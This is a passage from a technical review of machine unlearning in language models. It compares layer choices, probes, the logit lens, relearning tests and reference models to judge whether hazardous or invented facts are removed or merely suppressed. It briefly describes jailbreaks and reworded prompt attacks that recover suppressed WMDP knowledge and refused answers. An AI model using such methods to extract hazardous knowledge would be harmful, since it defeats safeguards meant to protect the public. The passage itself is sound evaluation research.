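Lower scores are better. Yan and colleagues conclude that middle-to-late layers, especially those near the output, give the best balance. The three best layers are in the second half, but layer 21, only two layers from the best, was the worst of all twelve on verbatim text. The answer scores averaged 38.4 over the four earliest layers they tried and 35.4 over the four latest. Because scores jump so much between neighbouring layers, much of this small difference could be due to chance variation between training runs.

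Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, found another range by testing different layers for a safety application. They ran gradient ascent on harmful answers in Llama-2-7B-Chat, editing a small group of adjacent MLP layers each time. Editing layers 8 to 12 kept general accuracy within about 0.15% of the original and improved resistance to a jailbreak attack more than fourfold. They did not test whether the harmful knowledge was gone, so these may be the best layers for changing how the model responds to an attack rather than for removing the knowledge.

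### Why the answers differ

The studies varied different things from layer to layer and scored them differently, so their best layers are not competing estimates of one quantity.

| Source | What varied between layers | What decided the choice | Layers favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Where features are steered | Drop in WMDP cybersecurity score | 3 of 26 |
| Fang and colleagues | Which MLPs are edited | Forgetting and general ability | 6 to 9 |
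| Li, Shi and colleagues | Which MLPs are edited | Jailbreak resistance and general accuracy | 8 to 12 of 32 |
| Lin and colleagues | Which MLPs are edited | Tracing effect and general ability | Middle layers |
| Yan and colleagues | Where a probe supplies the loss | Resistance to relearning and retained ability | 18, 23 and 32 of 32 |

Steering probably has a larger effect at early layers because a change at layer 3 passes through every later layer, each of which can amplify it. The norm of the hidden states also tends to grow with depth, so adding a vector of fixed length changes them proportionally more near the input. Neither effect depends on where the model stores its knowledge of cybersecurity.

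Weight edits in late layers may act after the model has retrieved the fact and attention has copied it to other tokens, but edits in layers that are too early disturb processing that other facts need. This trade-off could explain why editing worked best somewhat before the middle layers in KUDA, though the best depth will vary with the model and the forget set.

The late layers in the Harry Potter study are compatible with this, because the layer number there marks where the probe's loss applies. A loss at layer 23 sends gradients to the weights of every layer up to 23, including the early ones, while a loss at layer 4 reaches only the first four. RMU, in contrast, freezes all but three layers, so its edits stay close to the layer where it computes the loss.

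### Whether locating a fact helps to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers, mainly in GPT-J, and checked whether edits worked better at layers where tracing had found a larger effect for the same fact. They found almost no relationship. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing effect at that layer did.

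One possible reason was that editing usually inserts a new answer, while tracing measures how the model recovers the old one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried several versions of the editing task that were closer to tracing, including one that erased the fact. Tracing helped predict editing success in only one version, and even there the choice of layer was a much better predictor.

Tracing can correctly identify where a model retrieves a fact and still fail to predict where an edit will change the answer, because all layers add to the same residual stream. Suppose GPT-2 Small looks up Velda Orrin's birth city, Lisbon, at layer 5. An edit at layer 3 could write "Oslo" strongly enough to outweigh what layer 5 adds, and an edit at layer 8 could replace Lisbon with Oslo after the lookup. Both edits would count as successful, although neither changes the weights that hold the fact.

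But unlearning has to do more than change the answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo et al., 2024) compares edits to components chosen by different localisation methods. Some methods, including causal tracing, select components by their effect on the output. Others select components that produce a known intermediate result, such as the MLPs that turn an athlete's name into a representation of their sport. Guo and colleagues found that editing these lookup MLPs made unlearning more robust when they changed the format of the question or tried to retrain the model on the forgotten facts. It also caused fewer side effects than the baselines. They tested this in several models, using facts about athletes and CounterFact, a collection of general facts.

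The two findings are compatible if editing any of many layers can change an answer, but editing fewer of them can remove the fact behind it. Hase and colleagues scored edits mainly by the model's output, which can change whether the fact is removed or only suppressed. The differences Guo and colleagues found appeared in tests that suppression tends to fail. Their result is limited to facts with a clear subject and attribute. Nobody has identified a comparable lookup mechanism for a field as broad as virology, where one question may require many facts and some reasoning.

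### From a shortlist to a choice

In practice, researchers can treat the layer curve as a shortlist and let trial edits decide. For invented birth cities, the procedure could look like this:

1. Plot the original model's layer curve at the last token of the name and at the last token of the prompt. Note where accuracy first rises above chance at each.
2. Pick about four windows of three or four adjacent layers. Most should start at or before the first rise at the name. One should lie near the peak of the curve, to test whether editing there is really worse.
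3. Unlearn at each window with several strengths, and compare windows at settings that forget equally well.
4. Choose the window on one set of forget and retain questions, then report its scores on another.

Adjacent layers are a sensible default because Fang and colleagues found that skipping layers sometimes removed slightly more knowledge but often reduced general ability. The updates for testing four windows of layers at three strengths each would take a little over an hour with a method as fast as KUDA.

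The third step matters because a weak edit nearly always looks gentler than a strong one. When Fang and colleagues compared KUDA with RMU, they tuned both to forget about equally before comparing their MMLU scores. They also made the trade-off harder by replacing Wikitext as the retain text with harmless text close to the hazardous subjects. RMU then scored 51.9% on MMLU and KUDA 54.5%, compared with about 57% for both when the retain text was unrelated.

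The retain questions should likewise cover facts closely related to the forget set, such as the birth cities of other invented people or the other facts about Orrin. For WMDP biology, introductory virology is a good choice because RMU erased much of it while barely changing the overall MMLU score.

The forget questions should use wordings that did not appear in the unlearning data. A short relearning run is also worth adding for each window, because the twelve layers in the Harry Potter study looked alike until Yan and colleagues retrained the models. Repeating the best two or three windows with different random seeds would show whether the gap between them is larger than the variation between runs.

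## Measuring an unlearned model with probes

After a trial edit has lowered a model's score, probes can test whether the answers are still readable inside it. The standard protocol compares the model before and after unlearning:

1. Fix the questions, the split into training and test sets, and the token before looking at either model.
2. Train a fresh probe at every layer of the original model.
3. Train another set of fresh probes on the unlearned model, choosing the penalty again at each layer.
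4. Score both sets on the same held-out questions, and plot the two curves beside each model's output accuracy and the level of chance.

Suppose unlearning lowers GPT-2 Small's output accuracy on birth cities from 100% to 10%, while probe accuracy at layer 9 falls only from 92% to 85% (again, invented numbers). The share of readable knowledge that survived is

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_0}{p_{\text{before}} - p_0} = \frac{85 - 8.3}{92 - 8.3} \approx 0.92$$

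where $p_0$ is chance, one in twelve. The model has mostly suppressed the cities. If probe accuracy had fallen to 12%, the share would be 0.04, which would be compatible with removal. The ratio is meaningless if the original model's probe was already close to chance, because the denominator is then mostly noise.

Both curves use the same test questions, so only the questions on which the two probes disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose there are 637 questions, including 100 that only the original model's probe gets right and 60 that only the unlearned model's probe gets right. The difference is 6.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.0. Treating the two scores as independent could give a standard error of up to 2.8 and hide a real change.

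A researcher can use the layers below an edit to check the comparison without extra work. RMU leaves layers 1 to 4 of Zephyr-7B unchanged, so the probe curves for the original and unlearned models should match there. If they don't, the researcher has probably processed the prompts differently for the two models.

*LUMOS* (2026) uses a version of this protocol with a yes-or-no label. It pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, trains a standardised logistic regression on the last token's hidden state at every layer, and picks the layer with the best AUC on development questions. The score is the average probability that the probe gives to the correct answers in the test set. A second metric is needed alongside it, because a probe that gave every answer a probability of 0.9 would also score 0.9. The incorrect answers come from the model's own output where possible, so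 if an unlearned model writes gibberish, a probe can separate them from correct answers without relying on factual knowledge. Using the same incorrect answers for both models would avoid this.

### Fresh and reused probes

Training a fresh probe on the unlearned model tests whether any linear readout can find the answer, whereas reusing a probe trained on the original model tests only whether the answer is still encoded in the same way.

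The difference is easiest to see if unlearning merely rotates the hidden states, so that $h' = Rh$ for some rotation $R$. No information is lost, and a fresh probe can learn the rotated weights $Rw$, which give

$$(Rw) \cdot (Rh) = w \cdot h$$

and therefore exactly the old predictions. The reused probe computes $w \cdot Rh$ instead, which may be no better than guessing.

A constant shift can have the same effect. If RMU moves all hazardous text close to the vector $c\,u$, a reused probe gives every question nearly the same scores and so picks the same letter almost every time. Its accuracy would be about 25% even if the small remaining differences between questions still encoded the answers. A new probe trained on standardised values could detect those differences.

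A reused probe's failure is therefore only weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, but its success is strong evidence that the knowledge survived, because the probe never trained on the unlearned model and could not have learned the answers that way. Shrivastava and Holtzman reused probes to study questions that chat models refuse to answer. They trained the probes on base models, which had not learned to refuse, and applied them to the chat versions. On many attributes, these probes predicted the chat model's suppressed answers about as well as probes trained on the chat model. They worked best for countries and often failed for political figures and invented names, although probes trained on the chat model frequently did badly there too. Chat training seems to have left many of the original representations in place.

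### A model that had not forgotten much

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) probed a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. The fine-tuning text replaced names and details from the books with generic ones. The model's familiarity with Harry Potter had fallen by 77% on the original measure, which uses GPT-4 to find references to the books in its completions.

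Lynch and colleagues used 1,239 two-option trivia questions for the probes, in an easy version and a hard version with more plausible wrong answers. They trained one probe per layer on the last token's hidden state, in both the original and the unlearned model. The probes did equally well on the two models for the easy questions, but the unlearned model's probes were slightly worse on the hard ones. On both versions, the probes were more accurate than the original Llama 2 model's own answers.

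They also tried *unsupervised* probes, which look for a direction that consistently separates the two answers and use labels only to decide which end means "correct". These gave similar results on easy questions but were less stable across the unlearned model's layers. On hard questions they barely matched the models' own answers.

The supervised probes show that the books' contents could still be read from the unlearned model, but this knowledge was hardly hidden, since the model answered the two-option questions nearly as well as the original when asked directly. It had mostly stopped using Harry Potter vocabulary, which the familiarity score measures. The high accuracy on easy questions is also hard to interpret, because a probe could learn to spot implausible answers without using knowledge of the books. Probing a model that was never trained on the books would show how much this contributes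 to the accuracy.

### Low curves on WMDP

Li and colleagues got the opposite result with RMU. Their four-way probes scored near chance on both biology and cybersecurity, in both model sizes they probed. RMU had cut output accuracy on biology to 31.2% in Zephyr-7B, and from 75.3% to 30.7% in Yi-34B. The team concluded that RMU does more than superficially mask the information.

The probe result adds less to the output result than it seems to, because the model's output layer is itself a linear readout of the normalised last hidden state. An ideal linear probe on that state would be at least as accurate as the model's own answers, which score 31.2% on Zephyr-7B. With 1,273 questions, that score is about five standard errors above guessing. Probe scores slightly above chance are therefore roughly what the output accuracy already implied. The probes found no large store of hidden answers, but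 they could not show that the model retained less knowledge than its own answers revealed.

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, repeated the test on Zephyr-7B with two more methods. Their own method, erasure of language memory or *ELM*, uses the model's ability to imitate people with different levels of knowledge. Let $c_+$ be an introduction attributing a text to a novice and $c_-$ one attributing it to an expert in the hazardous subject. ELM trains the model towards the distribution

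$$P_{\text{erased}}(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x \mid c_+)}{P(x \mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $P$ comes from the original model and $\eta$ sets the strength. Words that an expert would be likelier to write become less probable. The training changes small add-on matrices in the early layers only, with a second loss to preserve the model's behaviour on unrelated text. The other method, *RepNoise*, combines gradient ascent with a loss that pushes hidden states on harmful text towards random noise.

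| Zephyr-7B | Biology, output | Cybersecurity, output | Linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 44.3% | |
| RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | Low at all layers |
| ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | Low at all layers |
| RepNoise | 29.7% | 37.7% | Partial retention, mainly of cybersecurity |

The surviving knowledge that probes seem to have found in the RepNoise model was already visible in its outputs. The model scored 37.7% in cybersecurity, so it kept about two thirds of the original model's advantage over guessing. In this comparison, the methods ranked in much the same order whether judged by probe results or by outputs.

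### Why RMU's low curve is hard to read

Gandikota and colleagues also measured the length of the hidden states at each layer. On hazardous text, both RMU and ELM produced abnormal lengths in the early layers. The lengths returned to normal around the middle of the network in the ELM model but stayed abnormal to the end in the RMU model. RepNoise changed the lengths very little.

Abnormal hidden states can make a probe fail even when the answer is still present. In the two-class model from the discussion of toxicity probes, the classes lie at $+a\,v$ and $-a\,v$ with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose unlearning adds unrelated variation of standard deviation $\tau$ in every direction. The best possible accuracy is then

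$$\Phi\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}\right)$$

For $a = 2\sigma$ and no added variation, this is 97.7%. With $\tau = 5\sigma$, it falls to about 65%, although the distance between the classes hasn't changed. If the added variation is confined to a few directions, an ideal probe could ignore it, but a probe trained on only 636 questions may not learn to.

The disruption also affects what the model computes. The layers above RMU's edit keep their original weights, but they may fail to retrieve a fact still stored in those weights when their input vectors are overlong. In that case a probe would miss the fact, because it reads only what the model has computed for a given prompt.

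We would expect RMU's flat curve whether the method had removed the facts or disrupted the mechanism that retrieves them. In later tests, researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy from the same model, which favours the second explanation.

ELM's low curve looks more convincing because its hidden states return to a normal length. But Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* that the curve depends on how they presented the questions. They trained probes at different layers of the original Zephyr-7B, the RMU model and the ELM model, so their comparison includes the unmodified model's answer-probe curve on WMDP questions.

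The ELM model answered about 30% of the biology questions correctly in their usual form. When Jang and colleagues presented the same questions differently, without adding any information about the answers, its accuracy rose to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. Probe accuracy on the ELM model was also high. The probe results for the RMU model were inconclusive.

The ELM model therefore still held much of the knowledge in its weights, even though probes could not recover it from the hidden states when the questions were presented in the usual way. Jang and colleagues describe this as suppression at the output level, but the probe results suggest that it happens earlier, since suppression at the output would leave the answer readable in the layers before it. A low probe curve is evidence only about the kind of prompt used, so the protocol should include several ways of presenting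 each question.

Averages can also hide differences between questions. The RMU model's most probable next token was one of the four answer letters on only 37% of the biology questions. Taking the most probable letter as the model's answer gave 39% accuracy on those questions and 25% on the rest, for the overall 30%. The first group may contain easier questions, or RMU may have disrupted the model less on them. Probe scores for each group, before and after unlearning, would help distinguish these explanations.

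### Reading the layers without training

The logit lens avoids the problem of training a classifier on a few hundred questions. At layer $\ell$ it computes

$$z_\ell = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

where $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the model's final normalising step. For a WMDP question, the answer at layer $\ell$ is whichever of the four letters has the highest logit in $z_\ell$. The lens cannot memorise answers, because it has nothing to fit.

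The lens is limited because it reads only directions the output layer uses. It misses answers encoded in other directions and answers that later layers have yet to turn into an answer letter. In the original Zephyr-7B, the lens could decode the correct answers at layer 19, but failure at an earlier layer doesn't mean the model had not yet retrieved the relevant facts.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used the lens to compare unlearning with ordinary safety training. They took the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B and trained two more versions, one with NPO and a retain loss, the other with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO, from which NPO derives, trains a model on pairs of answers. Here, it trained the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer for each hazardous question.

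| Zephyr-7B, WMDP biology | Model's own answer | Logit lens, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% |
| DPO refusal training | 27.9% | 48.2% |

The models answer almost equally badly after refusal training, NPO and RMU, but their scores under the lens differ. Comparing each model's best layer with the original's, refusal training left over half of the lens's accuracy above chance, NPO left a third and RMU a sixth. (The figure for refusal training is from the results table of Łucki and colleagues; their text gives 56%.) Picking the best layer on the test questions inflates these scores slightly. That could explain why the lens scores 1.9 points higher than the RMU model's own answers, but hardly the gains of 9 points for NPO and 20 for refusal training.

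Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning removes knowledge from the residual stream more effectively than refusal training does. The comparison supports this for knowledge the lens can read. The RMU result has the same problem as it did with the linear probes. The lens divides each hidden state by its size, so a large meaningless component shrinks any remaining signal about the answer. The NPO model's MMLU score had fallen from 58.1% to 52.1%, so general damage may explain some of its lost accuracy. But the refusal-trained model had lost even more on MMLU, and its answers were still the easiest of the three to read.

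A trained readout can recover answers that the lens misses. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained output layers on hidden states, and these layers could recover held-out answers from models that failed multiple-choice tests.

### Refused answers

Łucki and colleagues' refusal-trained model had learned to refuse one narrow set of questions. Shrivastava and Holtzman studied three chat models (Yi-6B-Chat and two sizes of Gemma 2) whose developers had trained them to refuse far more broadly. They asked for numbers that the models often declined to give, such as the rate of substance abuse in an occupation, and used the numbers that the models gave after jailbreaking as labels.

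The probes were linear regressions with a ridge penalty, which have an exact solution:

$$\hat{w} = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top y$$

Each row of $A$ is the hidden state for one entity, taken from the neutral sentence that only names it, and $y$ holds the model's numbers. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the correlation between predicted and actual answers on held-out entities was about 0.7 for most attributes and above 0.9 for some. The two smaller models had lower correlations, many of them around 0.6.

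A correlation of 0.7 means that the probe accounts for about half of the variation in the model's answers ($0.7^2 = 0.49$). This doesn't show that the model stores each number, because a probe could predict many statistics about an occupation from its typical pay or level of education. The labels come from the model, so predicting them well doesn't show whether the numbers are true.

Shrivastava and Holtzman then tested whether the suppressed information matched the models' behaviour elsewhere. They had the models compare pairs of entities, for instance by asking which of two occupations had more of some attribute, and used the choices to rank the entities. For some attributes of occupations, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation above 0.7 with this ranking. They take this as evidence that the models use the information. The correlation is suggestive but can't establish use, and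 they did not change the hidden states to see whether the comparisons changed.

### A forgotten class of images

Retraining an image classifier takes little compute, so researchers can add the comparison that the WMDP studies lack, a model retrained without the forget set. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used seven unlearning methods to make it forget aeroplanes. They then froze each network and trained a new linear output layer on all ten classes, including aeroplanes.

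| Model | Aeroplanes, own output | Aeroplanes, linear probe | Other classes, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Retrained without aeroplanes | 0.0% | 45.1% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 46.0% | 98.1% |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 49.4% | 85.2% |
| UNSIR | 0.0% | 54.2% | 23.9% |
| SSD | 0.0% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.0% | 70.2% | 96.5% |
| Amnesiac | 0.0% | 74.7% | 97.5% |
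| POUR-P | 0.0% | 83.4% | 98.1% |

Four methods reduced the network's accuracy on aeroplanes to zero, or within 0.02 points of it, but a new output layer could still recognise 70% to 83% of them from the network's representation. A user who saw only the network's answers would have concluded that all four methods had fully succeeded.

Chance is the wrong baseline here. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, but the probe on the retrained network recognised 45.1% of aeroplanes, even though that network had never trained on one. Features that distinguish birds from ships also help to pick out aeroplanes. By the earlier formula, SCRUB kept 41% of the readable information if $p_0$ is chance, but only about 2% if $p_0$ is the retrained network's 45.1%. The same change lowers POUR-P's share from 83% to 72%.

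The last column gives the probe's accuracy on the other images, which helps distinguish forgetting aeroplanes from general damage. UNSIR's score on aeroplanes is close to the retrained network's, but the probe could recognise only 23.9% of the other images because UNSIR had wrecked the representation as a whole.

SCRUB matches retraining on both probe scores but arranges images differently, so equal probe accuracy does not make two networks equivalent. On a measure of how similarly two networks arrange the same images, retrained networks averaged 0.80 with one another on aeroplanes, while SCRUB averaged 0.52 with the retrained networks. The different arrangement does not necessarily contain any more information about aeroplanes.

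These numbers don't carry over directly to language models. Recognising an aeroplane depends on visible features that a network can learn from other classes, but the name Velda Orrin gives no clue that she was born in Lisbon. A probe on a language model that never learned her birth city should therefore score close to chance. WMDP questions probably fall in between, because general biology knowledge and cues in the wording can help answer some of them.

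### The pattern across methods

The depth of the edited weights explains much of the variation between methods. When Kaleem let NPO change only GPT-2's last layer, the cities had to remain readable in the layers below it. ELM's loss also applies to the model's output, but ELM edits early layers, and the answers became unreadable through the rest of the network. RMU also edits early layers, and its probe accuracy is similarly low. An early edit can stop the answer from forming, which lowers probe accuracy in all later layers whether or not the facts are still in the weights.

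The loss in refusal training depends only on the output, so it doesn't push the intermediate layers to change once the model refuses. Łucki and colleagues' NPO model is a middle case. Its loss also acts on the output, and training could change every layer, but the logit lens could still recover part of the original model's knowledge.

A high probe score is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. If a model's own answers are near chance but a well-controlled probe can still identify the correct ones, at least some of the knowledge has been suppressed rather than removed. A low score can't distinguish removal from disrupted retrieval. RMU and ELM have the flattest probe curves on WMDP, yet researchers have since recovered much of the supposedly missing knowledge from both.

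## Comparing the unlearned model with reference models

A low probe score is easier to interpret when compared with the score of a model that never learned the facts. Researchers often use chance accuracy instead, but a model that knows none of the answers can still score above or below chance.

On multiple-choice questions, it will usually do better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest option answers 46% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Some questions also test harmless knowledge that an unlearned model should keep. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a manual check of 128 cybersecurity questions, which found 20 of this kind. The original model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% on the benchmark. If ideal unlearning kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and reduced the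 model to guessing on the others, the unlearned model would score

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

Scores can also fall below chance. Kaleem's never-taught models named the right birth city for 2% to 6% of the forget set, compared with 8.3% for guessing, though with only 48 people this gap could be sampling error. A clearer case is linear erasure, which changes hidden states so that no linear classifier can predict the city. After Kaleem applied it, held-out probe accuracy was 0% at every layer, probably because erasure gives the people born in each city the same average hidden state as everyone else. The forget set has four people born in Lisbon, so if three of their hidden states lie on one side of the average, the fourth must lie on the other. A probe trained on the three then tends to reject Lisbon for the fourth.

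### Present, absent and suppressed models

Kaleem compared the unlearned model with three kinds of reference model instead of chance. The 156 invented people form a forget set of 48, a retain set of 60 and a control group of 48 whom no model learns about. Each of the twelve cities is a single token for both GPT-2 Small and the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B-Base, so the probe, the logit lens and the model's own answer all concern the same token.

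- The *present* model learned all 108 people in the forget and retain sets. GPT-2 needed four passes through the 972 training records and Qwen3 needed three.
- The *absent* model started from the same base model and made the same number of passes, but without the 432 records about the forget set. Kaleem trained three of these for each architecture, with different random seeds.
- The *suppressed* models started from the present model and went through NPO with their lower layers frozen. In some, only the last layer could change, and in others about the last quarter of the layers.

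The frozen layers of a suppressed model still encode the facts, as in the earlier GPT-2 example. A test that can't distinguish a suppressed model from one that lacks the facts therefore can't show that an unlearning method removed anything.

### A matched operating point

To compare models that had forgotten about equally and suffered limited damage, Kaleem checked each run every 20 or 40 steps and kept the earliest version that met three conditions:

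- It answered at most 15% of the forget-set prompts correctly.
- Its accuracy on the retain set was at least 0.8 times the present model's.
- Its perplexity on ordinary sentences was at most 1.2 times the present model's. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

The suppressed models met these conditions easily, but the methods under test often did not. Two of three NPO runs on GPT-2 succeeded. Gradient difference failed on both architectures because perplexity rose too much before the model had forgotten enough. RMU never brought GPT-2's forget-set accuracy below 99% within the perplexity limit. One obstacle was that forget and retain prompts share most of their wording, so changing the hidden states for forget prompts made it harder to preserve those for retain prompts.

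On Qwen3, NPO qualified on all three seeds only after Kaleem relaxed the perplexity limit to 1.35, although one of those runs met the original limit. RMU narrowly qualified after Kaleem allowed it more steps, with a forget-set accuracy of 14.9% and a perplexity ratio of 1.195. Kaleem made both changes after seeing the first results and discloses this.

### Scoring against the absent model

Each test gives every person in the forget set a score, such as the probe's accuracy on prompts about Orrin. Kaleem compares a model's 48 scores with the absent model's 48 using the AUROC, the same statistic as the AUC. With $s_M$ for the score of a randomly chosen person in the tested model and $s_A$ for that of a randomly chosen person in the absent model,

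$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_M > s_A) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_M = s_A)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 means the test can't distinguish the two models. Suppose three people score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 in the suppressed model and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 in the absent one. The suppressed model's score is higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

The AUROC shows how reliably two models differ but not by how much. For that, Kaleem uses a normalised position,

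$$\mathrm{pos}(M) = \frac{\bar d(M) - \bar d(\text{absent})}{\bar d(\text{reference}) - \bar d(\text{absent})}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average score and the reference is usually the present model. This is the earlier formula for the share of surviving knowledge, with the absent model's score in place of chance. If probes score 10% on the absent model, 90% on the present model and 18% on an unlearned one, the unlearned model's position is 0.1.

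### What each test detected

The models' own answers could not separate suppressed models from absent ones. On the prompts used in training, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.55. The matched operating point nearly guarantees a low AUROC. If each person is scored as right or wrong, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference in accuracy, and that difference is small when one model has at most 15% accuracy and the other has 2% to 6%. Reworded prompts provide a fairer test because Kaleem did not select models by their accuracy on them. The AUROC on these prompts was 0.51 to 0.58, so rewording the questions did not expose the hidden facts either.

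The other tests did better. The table gives the AUROC against the absent model.

| Test | Suppressed models | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81 to 0.89 | 0.52 to 0.61 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, best middle layer | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.55 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Gain from relearning | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.61 to 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.82 |
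| Log-probability of the right city | 0.10 to 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.17 |

Comparing absent models with different seeds shows how much the AUROC varies by chance. On most tests, these comparisons gave AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.56. The log-probability test was noisier on Qwen3, with AUROCs from 0.37 to 0.63.

Unlearning did change the last layer of the suppressed models, yet the probes could still find the cities there.

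Models unlearned with NPO and RMU gave probe results close to those of the absent model and far from those of the suppressed models. On Qwen3, average probe accuracy on the forget set was 11% to 17% after NPO and 10% after RMU, compared with 10% for the absent model. Three quarters of the way through the network, the NPO models' positions were between 0.01 and 0.11 and the RMU model's was 0.00, while the suppressed models' were between 0.78 and 1.00. Relearning suggested that neither method had removed the facts, although the probe results alone would indicate that both had.

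### The relearning test

Relearning tests whether a model recovers some forgotten facts after training on others. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the people in the forget set into two halves.
2. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the birth cities of one half, and measure how much its accuracy rises on the other half.
3. Repeat the fine-tuning with people no model has learned about. This is the control arm.
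4. Put the absent model through the same steps.
5. Swap the halves, so that each person is left out of the fine-tuning at least once.

The cities are independent of one another, so learning that someone else was born in Oslo gives no information about Orrin. If the model starts to answer "Lisbon" for her after learning other people's birth cities, the link between her name and Lisbon was probably still in its weights. The control arm is necessary because any fine-tuning on birth cities can repair general damage or teach the model to answer such prompts with a city, and either effect could raise accuracy without recovering a specific fact. The comparison with the absent model provides a second check.

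By this test, all the NPO and RMU models gained more than the absent model. The evidence is strong for RMU on Qwen3 (AUROC 0.82) and weaker for NPO on the same architecture (0.58 to 0.61). With 48 people per model, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 can be as large as 0.06. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on only one absent model per architecture, so we don't know how much two absent models would differ. The three NPO runs on Qwen3 gave similar results, but all three use the same comparison model.

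The positions on this test are hard to interpret. The present model already answers everything correctly and has almost no room to improve, so its gain is close to the absent model's. Dividing by such a small difference can make the position very large. RMU's position of 3.2 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model had more than three times as much left to relearn as the present model.

The model unlearned with RMU may have relearned quickly because Kaleem's version changed only the MLPs in three of Qwen3's 28 layers, leaving most of the weights that produced the answer intact. Fine-tuning on a few people could undo the disruption in those three layers for everyone. More generally, Kaleem suggests that an unlearned model's weights may remain close to the solution it had learned, even when a probe can no longer read the result.

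Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used relearning on facts from pretraining, including WMDP questions. They fine-tuned both the unlearned and the original model on some of the facts and computed

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the other facts}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the other facts}}$$

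with both accuracies measured after fine-tuning. The rate was above 88% for every method they tried. Without an absent model, though, it isn't clear what rate would indicate removal. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model that only guessed would still have a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% is far above that, but 50% would be ambiguous.

Experiments on image generators provide another reason to include a retrained model. *UNO* (2025) fine-tuned unlearned generators and a retrained one on 20 examples of a forgotten class. Every unlearned model then produced that class less often than the retrained model did on handwritten digits, but more often on photographs of faces. Relearning more slowly than a retrained model is a departure from true forgetting, just as relearning faster is, and it can be detected only by comparing the two models.

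### Answers that are too unlikely

The last row of the table shows a difference in the opposite direction, with every unlearned model giving the right city a much lower probability than the absent model did. Kaleem measures the gap in *nats*, the units of a natural logarithm, so a drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

Chance is again a misleading baseline here. A model that divided its probability equally among the twelve cities would give the correct city a log-probability of −2.5 nats, but the absent model averaged −9.0 on GPT-2 and −11.4 on Qwen3. This is probably because fine-tuning on other people had made it name a city confidently even with no basis for choosing one. The NPO models averaged −33 and −36 on GPT-2, and the suppressed models −28 and −46.

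Some of this drop is general damage. NPO also lowered the probability of the right city by 10 to 17 nats for people in the control group, whom no model had learned about. Subtracting that leaves a drop specific to the forget set of 8 to 10 nats on GPT-2 and 13 to 32 on Qwen3. RMU did little general damage by this measure, and its specific drop was about 7 nats. The 95% interval for the specific drop excludes zero for every unlearned model.

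This *over-suppression* is easy to measure because it requires only the model's output probabilities. It shows that an unlearned model differs from one that never learned the facts, but not that the facts remain in its hidden states. It could even reveal the answer. If a model assigns reasonable probabilities to eleven cities for Orrin but almost none to Lisbon, someone who can see the probabilities might guess that Lisbon is the answer it was trained to suppress.

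### Why distance is a poor test

Kaleem also checked a rule from an earlier, unpublished version of the study. Under that rule, unlearning counted as specific to the forget set if the hidden states for the forget set had moved at least 1.5 times as far from the present model's as the hidden states for the control group had.

The rule got known cases wrong. On GPT-2, linear erasure had ratios of only 1.08 to 1.40, so the rule rejected it at every layer. On Qwen3, the rule accepted the last layer of a suppressed model whose other 27 layers had not changed. It also accepted the RMU model, which had ratios of 2.9 to 3.4, and rejected every NPO model.

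How far hidden states move is not a reliable measure of how much information they lose. A linear probe needs at most eleven directions to distinguish twelve cities, so erasing those directions from GPT-2's 768-dimensional hidden states may move them only slightly. Adding the same long vector to every hidden state moves them all far but removes no information.

### How far the experiment generalises

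Kaleem's models have 124 million and 596 million parameters, and they learned each fact during a short fine-tuning run. A real fact may appear in many documents during a large model's pretraining, and the model may store it more redundantly. Single-token answers also cannot capture knowledge that takes a sentence or a procedure to express.

The suppressed models hide facts in only one way, by leaving them in unchanged lower layers. Probes detect facts hidden this way well, but the experiment doesn't show that they would detect facts hidden in other ways. The comparison of methods rests on five NPO runs and one RMU run, so it gives little evidence about how often these methods leave facts behind.

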